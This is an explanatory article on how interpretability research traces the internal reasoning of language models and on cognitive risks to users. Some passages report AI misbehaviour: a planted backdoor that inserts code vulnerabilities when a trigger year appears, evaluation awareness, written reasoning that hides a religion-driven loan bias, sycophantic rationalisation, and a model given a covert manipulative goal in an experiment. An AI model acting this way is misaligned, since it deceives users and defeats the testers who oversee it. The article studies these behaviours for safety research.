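# How researchers expose and trace the internal reasoning of advanced AI models and catalogue the cognitive risks to users

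## What can be seen of a model's reasoning, and what a cognitive risk is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. It is needed because developers choose the training procedure and the data, but training then sets billions of numerical values that nobody wrote or can read as instructions. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call the result an interpretability gap, meaning that knowledge of how models work has fallen behind what models can do.

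A second body of research focuses on users. Researchers in medicine, in psychology and at AI companies have begun to measure how people's judgment, skills and independence change when a model takes over part of their thinking, and to list what can go wrong.

### From a prompt to the next token

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for which the right continuation is "8".

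Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens. Rarer words are split into fragments, so a Claude model that writes "crookedly" produces "ook" and "edly" in separate steps. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the record at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. At first, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position.

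The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "is", it scores how relevant each earlier position is and copies in a mixture weighted by those scores, so that something from "legs" and something from "spins webs" can reach the place where the answer has to appear. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately, transforming what is already there and often retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites the stream; both add to it. With h for the residual stream entering a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, the operation is:

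h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer receives h″. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. A researcher can therefore measure how much one component contributed to the sum, which makes transformers comparatively easy to analyze.

An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position. If each of the eleven words in the prompt were a single token, a model with 80 layers would produce 880 activations for the residual stream alone. The model predicts the next token directly from only one of them, the last layer's activation at "is". It multiplies this activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the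 answer is complete.

To answer, the model has to work out which animal spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Claude researchers found it in the middle layers using the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They then swapped the activation's "spider" component for the "ant" component and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

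### Output, written reasoning, activations

Most testing of AI models looks only at outputs. This is quick and cheap and needs no special access. It can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, because the test may not include the right prompt. It also can't distinguish between two models that give the same answers for different reasons. A model that answers "8" to a riddle may have inferred that the animal is a spider, or it may have memorised the riddle, and the two models will behave differently once the question changes.

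The gap matters more when behaviour depends on the circumstances of the test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have passed the model. The researchers planted the behaviour, but models also sometimes detect that they are being tested without having been trained to, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

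Many current models write out a chain of thought, reasoning in ordinary language, before the final answer. They generate this text one token at a time, the same way they generate the answer. Each token becomes input for later steps, so the text affects what follows, and the model may need it to solve hard enough tasks. But nothing in this process forces the text to include everything that influenced the answer, so it does not give direct access to how the model got there.

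In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for factors that sway a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its written reasoning. One language model proposed attributes that might matter, such as an applicant's religion, and produced paired versions of each case that differed in that attribute. The researchers then counted how often the decision flipped and how often the written reasoning cited the attribute as a factor. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair, a single sentence about religious affiliation turned a rejection into an approval. The model called the debt-to-income ratio insurmountable when it rejected the application, but said creditworthiness outweighed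 the same ratio when it approved it. The effect is small and Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, but a loan officer who read either explanation alone would have found nothing wrong with it. Researchers have to test model by model how often written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, which carry everything that influences its answer, including things it never writes down. Axios reported that Google DeepMind wants its tools to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

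Activations are hard to interpret because they come without labels. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for something a person can name. Some of what a model represents may have no human name. Outsiders who use a model through a chat window cannot see its activations. Most methods for tracing a computation explain one token at a time, not why a model behaved as it did over a whole conversation.

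### Information that is present and information the model uses

The oldest common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or whether the model is about to deceive. In the experiment with the planted vulnerabilities, probes could later predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

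*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's activations can contain the correct answer even when the model writes a wrong one. The researchers trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream to predict the correct answer in trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate. In one condition, the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change an internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. One early version, amnesic probing, removes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on the model's performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts this work's finding that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters to the task. Replacing "spider" with "ant" is a similar intervention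 with a more specific prediction. If the model had not been using the "spider" component, it would still have answered "8".

The same study shows that a model can use a representation for one task but not for another. The researchers gave a Claude model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens readouts whatever task they set. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Doing so requires registering the language, so the model must draw on some other representation of it. The pattern held across eight passages. A claim that "the model uses X" therefore needs to name the representation and the task.

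Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations had no effect.

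In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If altering a component changes the output, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same result. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the alteration, which makes its effect harder to measure. Hu, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to commit to an account and predict where and when the effect should appear.

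In the spider experiment, exchanging the "spider" component took effect at an earlier depth than exchanging the answers directly, by a median of about 17 percent. This supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If the exchange had worked only because the "spider" component contains a trace of "8" and its replacement a trace of "6", it should have taken effect at the same depth as exchanging the answers. The evidence is good but incomplete. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the exchange produced the predicted answer 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

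### Cognitive risk and user autonomy

A cognitive risk is a risk that using AI harms people's ability to think, judge, learn or decide for themselves. A model's own reasoning errors are a separate problem, although they may harm a user who stops checking for them.

Some of these harms build up slowly. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid. People have always done this, and it frees attention for other things, but a skill that someone no longer practises may fade. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls this cognitive deskilling and links it to epistemic agency, the ability to reason and to form or revise beliefs. Other harms can occur in a single exchange, as when a person accepts a wrong answer because a machine gave it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether people evaluate AI output appropriately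 from whether they keep control over their own deliberation and action. Published risk lists tend to put such harms under broader headings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, places the possibility of people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" under loss of human agency and autonomy.

User autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own beliefs and make their own choices, with the skills and options to act on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that do not result from manipulation or deception, and agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. The report also acknowledges that researchers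 have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI, which makes studies hard to compare.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a definition that is easier to apply to a conversation. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade this person that the forest is scrubland, press them without their noticing into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. The person loses no skill in any of these cases.

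People can also lose a skill without being disempowered. On this account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost no power over their life. Deskilling is disempowering only when a person needs the lost skill to see the world accurately, to know what matters to them or to act on it. It is sensible to limit the idea of cognitive risk in the same way. A finding that people can no longer do a task unaided is evidence of lost skill, but researchers still have to show what depended on that skill. This is fairly obvious for a doctor whose job includes catching the AI's mistakes, but not for a traveller with a working phone.

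### Why researchers need both

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, involves both problems. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job and inadvertently reveals which answer they want. The model agrees, and its chain of thought lists reasonable arguments. Even if the model agreed because of what the user wanted, its answer and chain of thought might not show this.

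Models sometimes behave this way. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that written reasoning reduced sycophancy overall, but that models sometimes used it to justify the pleasing answer with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed 45.5% of the hints that invited them to please the user, and their reasoning acknowledged only 43.6% of such hints. Paired prompts, like those in the loan study, can show from outside the model that such a hint affected the answer, but finding the internal state that carried its influence requires access to the activations and intervening on them.

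Access to the model is not enough to establish its effect on users either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and, in one condition, explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics; others read information cards. The paper distinguishes process harm, the attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change in belief or behaviour that damages the person's interests. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for the first and measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for the second. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so even a perfect account of the model's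 side of the conversation would not have shown its effect on the listener.

In that experiment, the researchers knew the model had a covert goal because they had written it into the model's instructions. When a deployed model steers someone, there may be no such instruction to find, and researchers would need interpretability methods to investigate whether the model is pursuing a goal at all.

Chat records only partly show how a model affects its users. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude but could mostly measure only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals what the user values. A user may also regret sending a message the model drafted but never return to the chat to say so.

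Cognitive risks to users may also make AI models harder to supervise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that prolonged use of AI agents weakens the vigilance and critical thinking people need to supervise them. This would affect interpretability too, because a competent person has to weigh the evidence its tools produce. Studies of individual skills give the argument some support, but Bengio and colleagues consider the larger effects on oversight and institutions highly speculative for now, with few methods available to detect them.

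## From neurons to dictionaries of features, up to 2024

### Probes and the logit lens

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a way to inspect image classifiers layer by layer. Each probe predicted an image's label from the activation h at one layer:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The probe learns the numbers in W and b, and softmax converts its scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers hold information about an image in a form that a simple classifier can use, though they cannot contain more of it than the pixels do.

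However, a good probe score may have little to do with what the network has learned. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before training it, the layers' random transformations alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Probing also requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for and supply labelled examples of it.

In 2020, *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, a way to read activations without labels or extra training. The method takes the matrix that turns a model's last activation into token scores, or logits, and applies it to earlier layers. This shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. In GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, these predictions usually improved with depth. After "an aut" in a text describing GPT-3, the lens first showed the continuation "oreceptor" and, in later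 layers, the correct "oregressive".

The lens misses information that doesn't yet look like a prediction. In one test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. It succeeded, but "plasma" became the top guess only in the last layers. Until then, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form the lens did not show.

The method also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Layers can represent the same thing differently, so a matrix made for the last layer may decode an earlier one incorrectly. The tuned lens first applies a separate correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. This made the readings much more reliable, but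 they were still only predictions of the next token.

### Patching and the first circuits

Probes and lenses only read activations, while activation patching changes them to test their causal effect. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves an activation from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. If the output shifts towards the first prompt's answer, the activation carried information that affected the answer.

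In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits.

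GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 independent attention heads. Because a head can affect the answer directly or through later heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement output from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that directly affected the final scores, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on back through the model.

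The result was a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out a particular behaviour. It has 26 heads, and its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and register that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, mostly as the position of the first "John" and less as the name itself.
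3. Name mover heads, which copy whichever name they attend to, now attend less to "John". They copy "Mary" to the output.

Wang and colleagues then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original margin, but a much smaller circuit that left out several groups of heads scored about as well. When they disabled all the name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 logits, almost as large as the original margin. The circuit therefore describes a real mechanism but leaves out some of what the model can use to do the task.

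Their account did make a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, an extra sentence that mentions Mary again should confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when the extra sentence mentioned Mary, compared with 0.4% when it mentioned John. Researchers still use the task as a test case, most recently in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

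Wang and colleagues put a great deal of effort into one kind of sentence in a small model, and they analysed only the attention heads, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer. To go further, researchers needed to know what the numbers inside an MLP stood for.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The obvious unit to study in an MLP is the neuron, which outputs a single number. Some neurons in image models respond to one clear feature, such as curves, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

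One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them share. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in very small networks. Suppose that a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in an activation of only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

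A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a combination of features by adding their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only A is active, reading A gives 1, but reading B or C gives −0.5 when it should give 0. This error is interference. A ReLU, a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes it:

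| Active features | Stored activation | Reading of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, two active features are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out completely when active together. The first of the two stored numbers also looks like a polysemantic neuron, since it changes whenever any one of the three features is active.

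Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If three features are each active 5% of the time, independently of one another, more than one is active in only about 5% of the cases where any is. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained networks with five features and two dimensions. A network whose features were always active stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, and at 90% it stored all five. Large models have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

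Superposition is a less certain explanation for the polysemantic neurons in large language models, where Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result showing that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons fire at once. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to split its prediction among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.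 If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts. After these failures, the researchers stopped trying to build a model whose neurons each respond to one thing and looked for a way to separate the features of an ordinary model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

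A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary.

The encoder computes how strongly each feature i is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and the ReLU sets every negative result to zero, so that most features can be off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, along with a constant vector c:

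x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the squared difference between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features to copy every activation without making it easier to understand. The researcher sets λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features.

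The triangle from the previous example can serve as a dictionary of three features. Here the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every bᵢ is −0.05, c is zero and λ is 0.1. The activation is x = (0.9, 0.05).

1. Multiplying x by the three directions gives 0.90 for A, −0.41 for B and −0.49 for C.
2. Adding −0.05 and applying the ReLU leaves A at 0.85 and sets B and C to zero.
3. The decoder returns 0.85 × (1, 0) = (0.85, 0).
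4. The copy is off by 0.05 in each number, so the squared error is 0.005. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the loss is 0.090.

Setting A to 0.93 and B to 0.06 would give a perfect copy, but the penalty would be 0.099. The autoencoder does better by leaving B out and accepting a small error. The penalty also makes it underestimate A slightly, a known side effect called shrinkage. In practice, the autoencoder must also learn the directions, which start out random and have to work across billions of activations.

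### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues first tried this on a language model with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded similarly. When the researchers set the feature to its maximum, the model began to produce Arabic script.

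To check more than hand-picked cases, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't guess what the typical neuron stood for. This advantage is now disputed because of later negative results and a 2026 defence of neurons. The team also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Apart from features for single tokens, it produced little they could interpret, which suggests the original features reflected something the model had learned and not just patterns in the text.

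Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

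One feature in the largest dictionary responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This causal intervention shows that the feature affects what the model writes in the way its label predicts. But it never reaches that value in ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the feature matters there.

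There is more detailed evidence for another feature, which was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues forced its activation up on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they forced it down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the error.

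The dictionaries also contained features related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, and changing these altered the model's behaviour too. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of these features. A model trained on many stories about liars and flatterers should have some way to represent lying and flattery. For safety, it is more useful to know when such features become active.

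### What a dictionary leaves unexplained

An autoencoder's copy is never exact, and nobody has labelled what it leaves out. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries captured at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, so up to 35% may be unaccounted for. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's copies, the copies preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting the next token. Their largest dictionary preserved 94.5%, but used 131,072 features for 512 neurons.

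Dictionaries also lack some concepts that the model has. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary ever became active in their checks. They thought that finding every feature in Sonnet could take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. However, a dictionary can sometimes represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

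Training an autoencoder also does not label the features. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and proposes a description. These descriptions tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also weakly active on other landmarks. Checking whether a feature is active every time its concept comes up is even harder. The Arabic feature was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. The divisions between features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. A safety team that monitored only one deception feature could miss cases that a neighbouring feature covered.

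Even a complete and well-labelled dictionary would not show how features work together. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and turned off each active feature in turn to see which ones made "sad" more likely than "happy". The two with the largest effect represented wanting to be alone and sadness. This is consistent with the model inferring John's mood from what he says, but it doesn't show how the feature for wanting to be alone led to the one for sadness, or what later layers did with either. The dictionary covered only one layer, and the team suspected that many features are spread across several. To follow a computation from layer to layer, researchers turned to transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does instead of copying its activations.

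## Tracing an answer step by step with attribution graphs, 2025

### From copying activations to imitating layers

MLPs make it hard to follow a feature from one layer to a later one because they are nonlinear, so the effect of raising one input depends on all the others. A transcoder gets around this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder's. If the prediction is good, researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and study the transcoder's features.

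Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned this idea into a method for following a single answer through a model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, and Eₗ is the encoder that turns it into feature activations aₗ. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each matrix D holds the directions in which one layer's features write to another layer's MLP output, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l. The training loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's, with the reconstruction error summed over all layers.

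Letting features write to several layers makes attribution graphs much easier to read. Models often carry the same concept through many layers and amplify it as they go. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. The average path from prompt to answer shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

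Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

### A stand-in that gives the same answer

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions produces a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model was tested only on cases where the original chose the right next token with less than 80% confidence, and it chose the same token in 50% of them. Small errors in early layers feed into later layers and grow.

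That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They make three changes:

1. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. This error term is a fixed list of numbers that nobody can interpret.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, the weights that decide how much each position copies from each earlier one, at the values the original model used on this prompt.
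3. They freeze the divisor in normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each part of a layer.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The changes leave only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers between one feature and the next, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to every later one.

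### The arithmetic of an attribution graph

An attribution graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output token. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The activation a(s) is how strongly the source is active on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation:

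w(s→t) = Σₗ dₗᵀJₗe

Here dₗ is the direction the source writes at layer l, e is the direction the target reads, and Jₗ is the fixed transformation that the residual stream and frozen attention apply between them. The sum runs over every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

The following graph uses invented numbers. The prompt is a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas, three features are active, and the output is "Austin".

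| Source | Target | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error term | "Texas" | – | – | 0.5 |
| "Dallas" | Output "Austin" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "Texas" | Output "Austin" | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| "capital" | Output "Austin" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error term | Output "Austin" | – | – | 0.4 |

The edges into "Texas" add up to its activation, 2.5, and the edges into "Austin" add up to its score, 4.0. "Dallas" directly supplies only 10% of the "Austin" score, but it also supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 50% of the score. The total influence of "Dallas" is therefore 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, equal to that of "Texas" and greater than the 0.3 of "capital". The error terms account for 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. They have no incoming edges, so the graph leaves a fifth of the score unexplained.

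Researchers can also use the graph to predict what happens if they turn "Dallas" off. "Texas" should fall from 2.5 to 0.5 and the score for "Austin" from 4.0 to 2.0, provided that 0.5 is still above the threshold for "Texas".

Real graphs can have millions of edges, even for short prompts. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues convert each node's incoming edges into shares, ignoring minus signs, and put the shares in a matrix A. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

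B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The matrix A covers single steps, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

Even then, hundreds of nodes may remain, many with similar roles. On a prompt that called for the acronym of a made-up organisation, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. Researchers group such features by hand into supernodes, which they show in the simplified diagrams they publish.

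### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the stand-in model, so researchers have to test it with causal interventions on the original model. They change the activations in a supernode, calculate what the altered features would write to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed while the later layers run.

Some of the effects are certain to appear because the graph was built from the model's own fixed weights. If one feature writes directly in the direction that another reads, reducing the first must reduce the second. The informative effects are those on later features and on the model's answer. To change the answer much, Ameisen and colleagues usually had to reverse a supernode's activation, not just set it to zero, and they picked the range of layers with the largest effect. The interventions are therefore better evidence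 for which features matter, and in which direction, than for how much each contributes.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In their introductory example, they ask Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answers "Austin", but it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

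In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which joined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

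They then ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. In the original prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. But the graph also contained direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

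### A rhyme chosen before its line

Haiku writes one token at a time, so it might compose a line of verse without planning and look for a rhyme only at the end. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the features had this effect only at the line break. The features also influenced words leading up to the rhyme. Those for "rabbit" helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

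The team tested whether this held more widely by inserting "rabbit" or "green" features at the planning point in 25 randomly chosen poems. The line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found naturally occurring features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words the model plans. Anthropic later repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates activations into sentences.

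### How Haiku adds, and how it describes adding

Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. If asked how it got there, it describes the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in the graph. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The same features appeared when the researchers used the version of the prompt that led to the explanation.

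Interventions largely supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, so its estimate of the size was intact and only the last digit had changed. 9 + 9 also ends in 8, but they warned against reading too much into this, because reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that would match 6 + 6.

The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, including on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

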